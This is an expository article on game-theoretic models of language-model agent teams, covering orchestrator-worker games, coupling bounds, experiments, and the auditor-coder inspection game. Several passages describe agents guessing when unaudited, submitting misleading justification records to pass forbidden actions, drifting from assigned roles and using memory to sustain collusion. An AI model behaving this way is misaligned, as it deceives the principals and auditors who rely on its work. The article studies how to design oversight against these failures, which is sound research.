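# Supervisory roles and game-theoretic objectives in teams of language-model agents

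## Agents, supervisory roles and the games that describe them

A team of language-model agents is a group of AI systems that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages to complete it. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers often have some agents direct or check the others, hoping that a supervised team will make fewer mistakes than one model working alone. Developers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, to analyse these teams and set the rewards that train them.

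van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects of their actions and use that feedback to adapt. In their account a language-model agent has two parts, the model and a "harness", which is ordinary computer code wrapped around the model. The harness composes the prompt, processes the answer, calls external tools and keeps track of the state of the task. It then calls the model again, and the loop runs without a person steering each step. Because the harness supplies the instructions, tools and memory, a developer can build several different agents from one model.

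The simplest supervised team is a pair in which one agent writes and the other criticises. Larger teams often copy human organisations. In MetaGPT, a framework that van Duijn and colleagues describe, agents take the roles of staff in a software company. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, engineers write the code and a tester checks it.

In a small software team, for example, an orchestrator receives a request, such as one for a date filter on a sales report, and splits it into jobs. A coder writes the filter. An auditor decides whether to write a test that might break the coder's program. A summariser condenses the log of the team's work so that the orchestrator can read it quickly. The company that runs the team is the principal, the party whose goals the team is meant to serve.

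### Roles and their authority

An agent in a supervisory role has the authority to direct, check, approve or reject other agents' work. An agent in a supportive role supplies something the others need, such as evidence or a summary, without judging their work. The coder produces the work that supervisors judge, so it is a worker and has neither kind of role.

| Role | Kind | What the role may do |
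|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Supervisory | Split the task, assign the parts, assemble the result |
| Auditor | Supervisory | Decide whether to inspect a piece of work, at a cost, and flag faults |
| Verifier | Supervisory | Judge whether a given answer or proof is correct |
| Peer checker | Supervisory towards an equal | Accept or reject a colleague's work while the colleague does the same in return |
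| Coder or other executor | Worker | Carry out an assigned job |
| Retriever | Supportive | Find evidence and hand it over without drawing the conclusion |
| Memory keeper | Supportive | Store and return what the team has established |
| Summariser | Supportive | Condense the record for other agents |

The kinds of role are harder to separate in practice than in a table. A summariser cannot reject anything, but if it omits a failed test, an orchestrator that reads only the summary will never learn of the failure.

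Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, specified this sort of authority for teams of up to twelve roles, including coordinator, planner, verifier, executor and summariser. Each role has a contract that lists required and prohibited behaviours. In one of their examples, an executor proposed to update the team's shared memory and mark a request as approved, although its contract left the update to the memory writer and the check on approval to the verifier. In another, a retriever went beyond its evidence and announced that the answer was yes. Either message might have been true and even useful, but the wrong agent sent it, and a reader who checked only the team's final answer could easily miss that fault.

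### A payoff table for the coder and the auditor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. In a basic game, each player has a set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that the consequence of a combination can be a prize, a victory or a feeling of guilt, and that the payoff is the player's evaluation of that consequence.

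In the software team, the coder either works carefully or guesses, where a guess is code that looks plausible but is wrong. The auditor either tests the code or skips the test. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the structure of a model in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The coder gains 2 when its code passes a test or is not tested, and loses 2 when a test shows the code is wrong. Guessing gives the coder an extra 1 whether or not it is caught. The auditor gains 3 for catching a guess, loses 1 for any test, and loses another 1 if the code it tested was sound. Each cell gives the coder's payoff first.

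| | Auditor tests | Auditor skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder works carefully** | 2, −2 | 2, 0 |
| **Coder guesses** | −1, 2 | 3, 0 |

A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff against what the other player is doing. If the coder works carefully, the auditor's best response is to skip, which gives it 0 instead of −2. If the auditor skips, the coder's best response is to guess, which gives it 3 instead of 2. When the coder guesses, the auditor can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by testing. When the auditor tests, the coder can raise its payoff from −1 to 2 by working carefully, and the cycle repeats.

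A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Writing sᵢ* for player i's strategy in the equilibrium and s₋ᵢ* for everybody else's, the condition is

Uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative sᵢ,

where U is the expected payoff. None of the four cells passes, because in each of them one player does better by moving. That rules out an equilibrium in pure strategies, in which each player simply picks one option. Players can also use mixed strategies, which attach a probability to each option. Against an auditor that tests half of all submissions, for example, guessing brings the coder an average of 1 (half of −1 plus half of 3), while careful work always brings 2. This game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the section on the auditor's incentives derives it.

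Giving each player only two strategies is a severe simplification. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, that a language-model agent's real options are all the texts it could write. "Guess" therefore stands for a very large number of different programs, and an analyst has to decide which programs count as "Guess".

Hao and colleagues also sort teams by how far the members' payoffs agree. In a cooperative team all members pursue a shared objective, and in a competitive one their objectives conflict. Most realistic teams lie between the two, and the survey writes the payoff of a member of such a mixed-motive team as

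uᵢ = αᵢ × (private payoff) + (1 − αᵢ) × (team payoff),

with αᵢ between 0 and 1. An auditor paid only for its own catches has α = 1, and one paid only for the quality of the finished software has α = 0. Much of the design of a supervised team comes down to choosing that number for each role.

### Commitment, shared quantities and repetition

The table assumes that neither player sees the other's choice before making its own. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the follower sees the leader's choice first. *CoNav-UAV* (2026), a paper on pairs of drones, defines it as a game in which the leader commits to an action, anticipating the follower's best response, and the follower observes that action and then best-responds.

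The order of moves can change the outcome. Suppose the coder moves first and must commit to one of its two options. If it works carefully, the auditor skips testing and the coder gets 2. If it guesses, the auditor tests and the coder gets −1. The coder therefore commits to careful work, and the principal gets sound code without any testing. Now suppose the auditor moves first under the same restriction. If it commits to testing, the coder works carefully and the auditor loses 2. If it commits to skipping, the coder guesses and the auditor loses nothing. The auditor therefore commits to skipping, and the principal gets faulty, untested code. This kind of model suits orchestrated teams because the orchestrator gives its instructions before the workers begin.

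Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. In these games, whenever a single player changes strategy, the change in its payoff equals the change in a shared quantity called the potential. A player that raises its payoff this way therefore also raises the potential, even if it considers only its own payoff. For example, suppose two coders work on modules that have no code in common, and each coder's payoff is the number of tests its own module passes. The total number of passed tests is then a potential, since a coder whose module passes three more tests raises the total by three. If the number of strategies is finite, the potential cannot rise forever, so a series of improvements by one player at a time must stop, and it stops at a Nash equilibrium.

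The coder and the auditor do not play a potential game. Each of the four moves around the loop in their table raises the payoff of the player that makes it, so a potential would have to rise four times and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

A repeated game is the same game played many times by players who can respond to what happened before. For example, a coder caught guessing in one game may face more tests in the next. Language-model agents need some form of memory to play this way, because the model itself retains nothing between calls. *PROVE* (2026) provides this memory in a game between two agents that check each other's work. In each episode, the agents exchange messages for five rounds, and then each accepts or rejects the other's work. Both see the resulting reward, and each writes a private reflection that stays in its memory for later episodes. Such memory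 lets agents learn from mistakes, but it can also help them sustain collusion, which is joint behaviour that serves the agents' own aim at the team's expense.

### Three ways a game enters a team

Researchers use the same terms for different things, so a claim about "the equilibrium" of a team means little unless the reader knows what the game describes.

Sometimes the game exists only in the analyst's description. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models a team as a leader-follower game in which the orchestrator chooses how to split the task and each worker has a payoff that measures the quality of its own part. The models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen, so no worker was trained to pursue its payoff. The paper proves that the workers eventually stop changing their answers if every change improves the worker's own part by more than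 a certain margin. The proof does not establish that real workers revise their answers this way, which would have to be checked by observing them.

A game can also supply a rule that applies while the agents run. In the same work, when an agent proposes an addition to the team's shared notes, the harness evaluates the notes with and without it and keeps the addition only if the measured error falls. This rule works on frozen models because it changes only the notes, not the weights. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) applies a leader-follower game at every agent turn. The leader issues a signal, the system limits it to a permitted range, and a follower model responds with a concrete action. The leader therefore influences resource use without setting it directly.

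Many run-time games exist only as words in a prompt. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) gave each agent a prompt containing its role, the rules and payoffs of the game, and a goal such as reaching a Nash equilibrium or maximising the welfare of all players. A separate model acted as game designer and could add statements to the players' prompts and change the number of discussion rounds. A rule in code binds agents much more strongly than a rule in a prompt, and *Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses both in one experiment. The program that runs its episodes rejects any tool call that the current phase does not allow. The instruction to maximise total reward across episodes appears only in the prompt, and nothing compels the agents to follow it.

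The game affects the agents most when its payoffs become training rewards. Agarwal and colleagues trained a coder, which they call the solver, together with an auditor. Given a programming problem, the solver writes Python code or abstains. The auditor sees the problem and the code, and either abstains or writes a single assert, a line that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. The researchers' system then runs the code against the benchmark's tests and the auditor's assert. It classifies the outcome, for instance as a correct solution, a caught bug, a silent failure or a false alarm, and gives each agent the corresponding reward. Training uses these rewards to update the solver's weights while the auditor's stay fixed, and then the auditor's while the solver's stay fixed.

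### In what sense a language model has a payoff

Agarwal and colleagues call an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal locally increases the probability of that behaviour. This operational definition does not assume that the agent wants something, as talk of payoffs would suggest. The model need not reason about rewards, or even have any information about them.

The training method, group-relative policy optimisation, has a model produce several answers to the same problem, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make answers that score above the group's average more likely. If guesses that the auditor misses score better than careful attempts, the next version of the coder will guess a little more often. Saying that the coder "has an incentive to guess" is shorthand for this shift in probability.

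Training also works locally, in that each update starts from what the model already does. A strategy that the model never tries earns no reward, however large its payoff in the table. A player in textbook game theory switches directly to its best response, whereas a trained model moves towards it in small steps while its partner is also changing. The equilibrium of a reward table is therefore a poor predictor of where training will end unless there is separate evidence that the updates lead there.

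The coder's extra payoff of 1 for guessing is less certain than its other payoffs, because the designer can set those but can only estimate this one. It corresponds to a term that Agarwal and colleagues reasonably assume, since earlier training on human ratings may already have pushed models towards plausible but incorrect answers.

A model whose weights are frozen has no incentive in the operational sense, because it receives no training signal. An analyst may still assign it a payoff, or a developer may state one in the prompt, but whether the model behaves accordingly is an open question. There is reason to doubt that it does, since van Duijn and colleagues conclude from a range of game benchmarks that interacting agents could reason about self-interest but failed to turn that reasoning into a strategic advantage. Some experiments involve both kinds of payoff. In *PROVE*, the agents see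 an in-game reward after each episode, while a separate training reward comes from fixed rules applied to the recorded episodes.

Neither kind is the same as what the principal values. Agarwal and colleagues score outcomes for the principal on a separate scale: 1.0 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 when the solver abstains, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1.0 for an error that nobody catches. They intend the order to matter more than the exact sizes. The designer chooses the agents' rewards so that the behaviour they produce scores well on this scale.

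Rewarding every agent only for the team's final result removes the conflict between private and team payoffs, but it doesn't ensure that agents keep to their assigned roles. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) calls one possible result role drift, in which, during training on the whole system, a component stops doing the job its prompt assigns while the system's final performance holds steady or even improves.

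## The orchestrator as leader and the workers as followers

An orchestrator affects the result mainly through how it splits the task, because the split determines what each worker tries to do well. In the sales-report example, suppose the orchestrator gives the date filter to one coder and the page that displays the report to another. The report can fail even if both coders do good work, for instance if the filter writes the day before the month and the page reads the month first. To choose a split, the orchestrator needs some idea of how much workers can harm the team while improving their own parts.

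The leader-follower game of Chen and colleagues puts a limit on that harm. If N workers each answer one subtask and worker i's answer is xᵢ, the utility of the team's combined output x is

U(x) = Σ uᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The local utility uᵢ scores the quality of worker i's part. For each pair of workers i and j whose parts interact, the coupling term ψᵢⱼ scores how well those parts fit together. Two numbers describe how entangled a split is. The first, k, is the largest absolute value that any coupling term can reach, and the second, d, is the largest number of coupled neighbours that any worker has. A worker's payoff is its local utility alone, so the worker coding the date filter gains nothing when the page displays the right dates.

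### Why a private improvement usually helps the team

When one worker changes its answer and the others keep theirs, the other workers' local utilities stay the same, so the team's utility changes by the worker's own gain plus the change in its coupling terms. Each coupling term can change by at most 2k, as when it falls from +k to −k, and the worker has at most d such terms, so the change in team utility differs from the worker's own gain by at most 2dk.

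That difference is a bounded error, called the slack, which would be zero in an exact potential game. The workers' game is therefore an approximate potential game with the team's utility as its potential. Suppose a coder with one neighbour makes a revision that raises its local utility by 0.3. If k is 0.05, the slack is 0.1 and the team's utility rises by at least 0.2. If k is 0.2, the slack is 0.4 and the same revision could lower the team's utility by as much as 0.1.

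The convergence proof follows from this. A worker revises its answer only if its own gain exceeds 2dk, so every revision also raises the team's utility. If each worker has a finite number of possible answers, the revisions must eventually stop, just as in an exact potential game. When they do, no worker can gain more than 2dk by changing its answer alone, so the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The theorem sets no useful limit on how many revisions this takes, and the number of possible programs is enormous.

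This game is much simpler than the one between the coder and the auditor. Each worker's payoff depends only on its own answer, so its best answer is the same whatever the others do. The workers would stop revising even without the margin of 2dk, because any private gain raises the sum of the local utilities, and that sum is an exact potential. The margin ensures that every revision benefits the team, but it also means that workers don't make improvements smaller than the margin.

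### What the orchestrator can guarantee

The orchestrator would like to choose the split that gives the highest team utility once the workers have settled. It cannot know in advance where they will settle, but it can work out a lower limit. Let J be the sum of the local utilities if every worker gave its best possible answer. A settled worker is within 2dk of its best, so N workers together lose at most 2Ndk. There are at most Nd/2 coupled pairs, since counting the neighbours of every worker counts each pair twice, and each pair can cost the team at most k. Subtracting both losses gives the bound that Chen and colleagues state:

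U ≥ J − 2Ndk − Ndk/2 = J − (5/2)Ndk.

Suppose the orchestrator can either fix the date format before the two coders start or let them choose their own. Fixing the format limits what each coder can do but leaves little room for a mismatch, so let J be 1.8 and k be 0.05. With a free format, each coder can do slightly better on its own part, but a mismatch does more harm, so let J be 1.9 and k be 0.2. With two workers and one neighbour each, the bound subtracts 5k, which guarantees 1.8 − 0.25 = 1.55 for the fixed format and only 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9 for the free format.

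The result can be better than the guarantee, though. If both coders do their best and their parts happen to fit perfectly, the fixed format gives 1.85 and the free format gives 2.1. An orchestrator that cautiously picks the split with the higher guarantee may give up a better result.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as teams grow. With ten workers, three neighbours each and k at 0.05, the orchestrator has to subtract 3.75. If local utilities run from 0 to 1, J is at most 10, so the guarantee is still useful. At k = 0.2 the subtraction is 15, which is more than J can ever be, so the guarantee is worthless. Software can easily be that tightly coupled, because one mismatch between two modules may break the whole program. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that bounded coupling may not hold in open-ended tasks.

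In the theory, the leader anticipates where the workers will settle and picks the best split, but the actual orchestrator is a language model that writes a split in response to a prompt. It has no list of splits with their values of J and k. It can improve from one episode to the next by revising its notes on strategy. Chen and colleagues bound the error of this process after a finite number of episodes, but they do not claim that it eventually finds the best split.

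### The Resource Contest experiment

Chen and colleagues tested their system in a game called Resource Contest, with all agents running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each worker has a hidden cap between 0 and 10. The workers probe these caps over multiple rounds, and in each round the orchestrator divides one unit of budget among the workers. The best possible reward in a round equals the highest cap, so the orchestrator needs to find out which worker has it. Feedback about the caps comes from the environment, so it is a grounded signal, meaning one that does not depend only on the agents' text.

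The workers share an execution memory, a set of notes on what they have found so far. Chen and colleagues compared the full system, which screens new notes by their measured error, with the same team without execution memory. They also compared it with ε-greedy, a simple rule that usually picks the option with the best reward so far and occasionally tries another at random. The figures are total rewards averaged over five runs.

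| Setting | Best possible | ε-greedy rule | Team without execution memory | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: caps 3, 5, 8; 15 rounds | 120 | 113.1 | 115.0 | 118.4 |
| Hard: caps 6, 7, 8; 20 rounds | 160 | 157.4 | 158.0 | 159.2 |
| Many: caps 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9; 20 rounds | 180 | 170.9 | 174.0 | 177.3 |

The full system earned between 98.5% and 99.5% of the best possible reward. Its mean regret, the total reward it missed, was 1.70, compared with 4.33 without execution memory. The relative improvement is large, but there was little reward left to gain, since the ε-greedy rule already earned 94% to 98% of the maximum. In the hard setting, memory added 1.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.3 between runs without memory.

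The memory mattered more in another setting, where the caps switched from 3, 5 and 8 to 9, 5 and 4 after ten rounds, so old notes pointed to the wrong worker. A team that measured its stored notes again under the new conditions moved to the right worker in 2.5 rounds on average and missed 12.6 points of reward after the switch. A team that kept comparing new notes with outdated measurements took 7.8 rounds and missed 38.2 points. A team whose gate judged notes only by their text did not detect the change within 20 rounds, which fits a theorem in the same paper on the limits of text-only checking.

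These results support using measured, up-to-date notes in an orchestrated team, but they are weaker evidence for the two-level game. The settings vary the caps and the number of workers but not the coupling between workers, and the score depends mostly on whether the orchestrator learns the caps. The paper's tests on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, also do not isolate the workers' behaviour, because they measure the whole system.

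### Other ways to coordinate a team

Chen and colleagues let workers pursue local payoffs and try to limit the harm this causes. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead presents ECON, a system whose training aims for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium among agents that lack some information about one another and act on probabilistic beliefs about it. In ECON, the missing information is what the other models have seen and done. A coordinator sends a short strategy to three execution models, which answer without reading one another's work, and then merges their answers.

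Each execution model's strategy in this equilibrium consists only of two numbers: the temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, and a penalty for repetition. A small trained network attached to each model sets these numbers, while the language model itself stays frozen. Restricting the game in this way makes it easier to prove that an equilibrium exists. The proof also needs each agent's expected payoff to be quasi-concave in its own settings, which rules out two separate peaks with a dip between them. Xie and colleagues attribute this property to their reward design, but it isn't obvious that a model's accuracy meets this condition as its temperature changes.

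They also prove a bound on regret, the total payoff lost over T steps compared with equilibrium play. The bound for ECON grows in proportion to √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, while the loss they derive for debate among models grows in proportion to T. The ECON bound relies on conditions under which the system's estimation errors and its distance from the best policy both shrink as training proceeds. Training ends when the coordinator's output and the training loss settle and the average reward passes a threshold. These criteria don't test whether one model could still gain by changing its settings while the others keep theirs, so the experiments do not show directly that the team reached an equilibrium.

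With LLaMA 3.1 70B, ECON outperformed a three-round debate on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored 81.5% using about 1,630 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while the debate scored 71.6% using about 2,155. The abstract reports an average gain of 11.2% over existing multi-model methods, but in the detailed results that figure is the gain over Tree of Thoughts, a search method. The gain over rStar, which the paper classes as a multi-model framework, is 6.4%.

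Xie and colleagues found that teams of different models usually did worse than teams of identical ones, and suggest that mixed teams have more trouble reaching equilibrium. A simpler possible explanation is that the mixed teams included smaller models. Three copies of LLaMA 3.1 405B scored 89.2% on MATH, while a team that replaced two of those copies with smaller models scored 85.5%. Among small models, the mixed team did better on MATH than the team of identical models, with 74.2% against 67.7%. Team size had a clearer effect. Beyond four execution models under one coordinator, results barely improved and sometimes fell. Nine execution models under three coordinators, with a central model above them, did 18.1% better than the original team of three.

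*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) coordinates language models without using an equilibrium. Its coordinator is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, of which fewer than 20,000 are trained. At each turn, the coordinator reads the conversation so far, picks one of seven larger models and gives it a role. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the current solution or asks for a revision. The process ends when a verifier accepts the solution or after five turns.

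The team has one objective, the probability that the final answer is correct. Xu and colleagues increase this probability with an evolutionary method that tries many slightly altered versions of the coordinator, scores each on real tasks, and averages them with more weight on the better ones. This formulation gives the larger models no payoffs and does not require the assumption that they respond rationally. If a model writes good code but verifies badly, the coordinator can learn to assign it coding rather than verification.

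With output length capped, TRINITY averaged 70.4% across four benchmarks, compared with 66.0% when the coordinator chose only the roles and GPT-5 did all the work. Removing the roles but keeping the choice of models reduced the average to 67.0%, so choosing the model and choosing the role both seem to matter. The method needs tasks with known answers for training, and it gives no guarantee for a new task or for a model that its provider has updated since training.

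*Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild*, by Wang, Shen and colleagues, again uses a leader-follower model. It treats assigning requests to models as a traffic problem, in which each model's delay combines its prediction errors with congestion. Its guarantee concerns the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest total cost that central planning could achieve.

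A standard example from traffic theory shows how a leader can reduce the price of anarchy. Suppose a slow model always takes one minute, while a fast model takes a number of minutes equal to the share of requests it receives. If each request goes to whichever model would finish it sooner, all of them go to the fast model, which then also takes one minute. A planner would send half to each, for an average of 0.75 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 1/0.75, or 4/3. If an orchestrator commits half of the requests to the slow model and leaves the rest to selfish routing, the rest go to the fast model and the average is again 0.75 minutes.

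Wang and colleagues prove that a leader's commitment on parallel routes keeps the price of anarchy below a constant, and argue that this also limits the influence of any single compromised agent. The guarantee applies to traffic at equilibrium, so it still depends on how the agents choose their routes.

One alternative is to learn the follower's behaviour from data. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* uses a controller that sets a quality target and a subsidy that lowers the token cost in the follower's objective. A model trained on examples predicts how much context, prompt detail and tool use the follower will choose, and the controller uses that prediction to plan. In a test of 300 turns, the system cut token costs by 17.4% without a statistically significant change in quality. The paper states that its game does not prove that the follower is a rational agent, and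 it describes the result as a promising operating point instead of a certified equilibrium.

### Do language models improve their own payoffs?

The convergence theorem assumes that workers recognise changes that would improve their own score, adopt them, and continue until no large improvement is left. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models can follow this rule but don't reliably do so unless instructed to.

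*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested agents in two standard games, one about sharing a network resource and one about rival firms choosing how much to produce. It reports that the agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium when the prompts described several rounds and a game in which both sides could gain. Most models could play a best response when the prompt gave them a utility function and told them to do so. A developer can therefore write the theorem's assumption into the prompt, although the agents then no longer do much of the strategic thinking themselves.

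In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed both repetition and communication, telling each of 13 models to maximise its own reward in a single round against a copy of itself. A score of 0 matched the worst symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy, and a score of 1 matched the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of two-player game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player brings a higher reward whatever that player does, most of the smaller open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. The agents must often have passed up a higher reward for themselves, which benefited the pair, perhaps because they reasoned that a copy would choose as they did.

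The same similarity hurt the players when they needed to choose different actions. Several open models scored below −0.5 in such games, close to the worst outcome, because identical models with identical information tend to make the same choice. An orchestrator can solve this problem by assigning the jobs. In larger games, between teams of two or three agents with three actions each, most of the 11 open models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so the result may not apply to stronger systems.

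Scarce resources are a more practical worry, because workers often share a budget or a tool. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), agents decided in each round whether to request one unit from a supply with a fixed capacity. An agent won a point for requesting when the supply sufficed, or for abstaining when it was overloaded, and lost a point otherwise. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had requested independently with probability one half, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds on average.

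That comparison shows that the agents managed the supply badly, but they may still have played rationally. The payoff rule has an equilibrium in which each of the four agents requests with a probability of about 65%, which overloads the supply in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to that figure, so part of the problem is the payoffs, which do not reward an agent for leaving capacity to others. The runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added, so model size may not explain the gap between 53.8% and 72.5%.

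The personality prompts provide better evidence against the premise. With three agents and a capacity of one, a team told to be cautious overloaded the supply in 25% of rounds, while a team told to be optimistic did so in 89%. The payoffs were the same for both teams, so an orchestrator that predicted its workers' behaviour from payoffs alone would have missed this difference.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a game, which included human participants, about commuters choosing between two identical roads. A road takes 20 units of time when empty and 100 when everybody uses it, so an even split gives the lowest average, 60. Agents that received the same warning avoided the less crowded road, whereas people took it. Avoiding that road makes sense for a traveller who expects all the others to rush there, but if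 every agent avoids it, the road stays emptier and any one of them would have travelled faster on it.

Liu, Riemer and colleagues report in *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games* that groups of language models often coordinate on equilibria with low welfare, and they train a separate controller to steer the group towards better ones. Models also do not cooperate reliably. Across the 1,535 high-stakes scenarios of *GT-HarmBench*, 15 leading models failed to choose the socially beneficial action in 38% of cases.

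Most of these games test a harder skill than the two-level game requires. Their players have to predict one another, whereas a worker in Chen and colleagues' model only has to improve its own part. Poor prediction therefore does not directly undermine the bound unless workers draw on the same budget or compete for the same tool. One worker's payoff then depends on what the others do, so the assumption of purely local payoffs fails. The prompt effects are a problem either way, because nothing ensures that a worker will keep revising until only small gains remain.

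### What the bound is worth without rational workers

Part of the bound survives if the workers fall short. Suppose each worker ends up at most δ below its best local utility, whether because it stopped early, misread the task or lacked the ability. The same addition as before then gives

U ≥ J − Nδ − Ndk/2.

Setting δ to 2dk recovers the original bound. The coefficient on Ndk drops from 5/2 to 1/2 because four-fifths of the original penalty came from assuming that workers stop within 2dk of their best. A developer now has to measure δ, which is not guaranteed to be small under the theory.

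This can change which split looks better. If both coders in the earlier example fall 0.3 short, the fixed date format guarantees 1.15 and the free format 1.10, so the large difference between the two almost disappears. If the free format also makes the coding easier and reduces the shortfall to 0.2, its guarantee rises to 1.30 and it becomes the better choice, but an orchestrator that only minimised coupling would still choose the fixed format.

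For finished work, a developer can drop J and δ as well. The team's utility is at least the sum of the workers' actual local scores minus Ndk/2. This bound follows from the definition of the coupling terms, so it holds whatever the workers did and whatever their incentives were. To use it, a developer needs trustworthy scores for the separate parts and a realistic value of k. The developer can estimate k only by putting the parts together and testing how they interact.

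## Why an auditor needs its own incentive to check

The scores for each part of a job can be trusted only if somebody checks the work, and checking takes money and computing time. An auditor that earns nothing by checking may stop. If it does, even a severe punishment for bad work has little effect, because nobody finds the bad work. Economists who study law enforcement have analysed this problem since the 1960s.

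In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) treated the probability of catching offenders and the size of their punishment as public choices, with the probability set through spending on police and courts. His offender is rational and breaks a rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that the best policy minimises society's total loss, which includes the harm from crime and the cost of fighting it. Because enforcement costs money, that policy doesn't eliminate crime.

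*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents. One agent proposes an action and submits a record to justify it, and an audit may expose an inconsistency in that record. Suppose the agent gains V if a forbidden action gets through and loses L if the audit exposes it. If honest and misleading records take the same effort to produce, the agent no longer expects to gain from misreporting once the probability of detection reaches V/(V + L). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, detecting one misleading record in four is enough, so random checks of a fraction of the work can deter misreporting. But the calculation takes the probability of detection as given and does not explain why the auditor would keep checking.

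### The inspection game

In the inspection game, the inspector is also a player. The central conflict, according to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), is that the inspector wants the other player to comply but would rather not have to inspect. Inspecting wastes effort if everybody complies, but the other player gains by breaking the rule if nobody inspects.

The coder and the auditor from the first section play this game. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but it has one in mixed strategies, in which each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between its two options. If either player strictly preferred one option, it would always choose that option and the cycle would start again.

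Suppose the auditor tests with probability q. The coder always gets 2 from careful work and an average of −q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 4q from guessing, so it is indifferent when q is 1/4. Now suppose the coder works carefully with probability a. The auditor gets an average of −2a + 2(1 − a) = 2 − 4a from testing and 0 from skipping, so it is indifferent when a is 1/2. In equilibrium, therefore, the coder guesses half the time and the auditor tests a quarter of the submissions.

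Agarwal and colleagues solve the general version. Their solver is "aligned" when it behaves as the principal wants, which here means working carefully. It receives a reward R, or a lower amount P if an audit finds misbehaviour. Misbehaving also gains it an extra G. The auditor gains C for a catch, and loses F for a false positive and K for every audit. An audit in this model sends the answer to a full review as a suspected error, so auditing sound work always counts as a false positive.

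The solver's advantage from being aligned is q(R − P) − G, and the auditor's gain from an audit is (1 − a)C − aF − K. Setting both to zero gives the equilibrium:

- probability that the solver is aligned: a = (C − K)/(C + F)
- probability that the auditor checks: q = G/(R − P)

The formulas hold when the gap between reward and punishment exceeds the gain from misbehaving and the catch reward exceeds the audit cost. Suppose the solver's reward is 1, its punishment is −1 and its gain from misbehaving is 0.5, while the auditor's catch reward is 1, its false-positive penalty is 0.5 and its audit cost is 0.2. The solver is then aligned with probability 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, and the auditor checks with probability 0.5/2, or 0.25.

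### The paradox of penalties

A principal who finds 53% too low might make the punishment harsher. Changing it from −1 to −3 doubles the gap between the solver's reward and its punishment, which halves the equilibrium rate of auditing to 0.125. The solver is still aligned 53% of the time, because its punishment does not appear in the formula for a. This is the paradox of penalties, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to the political scientist George Tsebelis.

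The harsher punishment makes misbehaviour less attractive at first. But as the solver becomes more careful, the auditor catches fewer errors and more of its audits lower its payoff, so it audits less. This continues until the solver is again indifferent between behaving and misbehaving. The auditor is indifferent between auditing and not auditing only when the solver is aligned 53% of the time.

The principal may even end up with more undetected errors. In this example, the share of answers that are wrong and unaudited rises from 35% to 41%. The principal's average value on Agarwal and colleagues' scale stays at about 0.07, because fewer false alarms offset the additional missed errors.

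To get more careful work in equilibrium, the principal has to change the auditor's payoffs. Doubling the catch reward to 2 raises the solver's probability of alignment to 72%, and halving the audit cost raises it to 60%. In both cases, the auditor still checks 25% of the time. The solver works more carefully because the auditor would otherwise check more.

People only partly follow this logic. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the punishment more strongly than they would in equilibrium. The paradox therefore gives reason to doubt that penalties alone will work, but it doesn't show that they have no effect on a particular pair of trained models.

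### Why training does not settle at the equilibrium

Nothing pushes the players back to the mixed equilibrium after a small disturbance. Suppose the auditor in the numerical example happens to check 30% of answers instead of 25%. Careful work now scores better than guessing, so training makes the solver more careful. Audits then lower the auditor's score on average, so training makes it check less, and its rate eventually falls below 25%. Guessing scores better again, errors increase, and the auditor returns to checking, so the pair can circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

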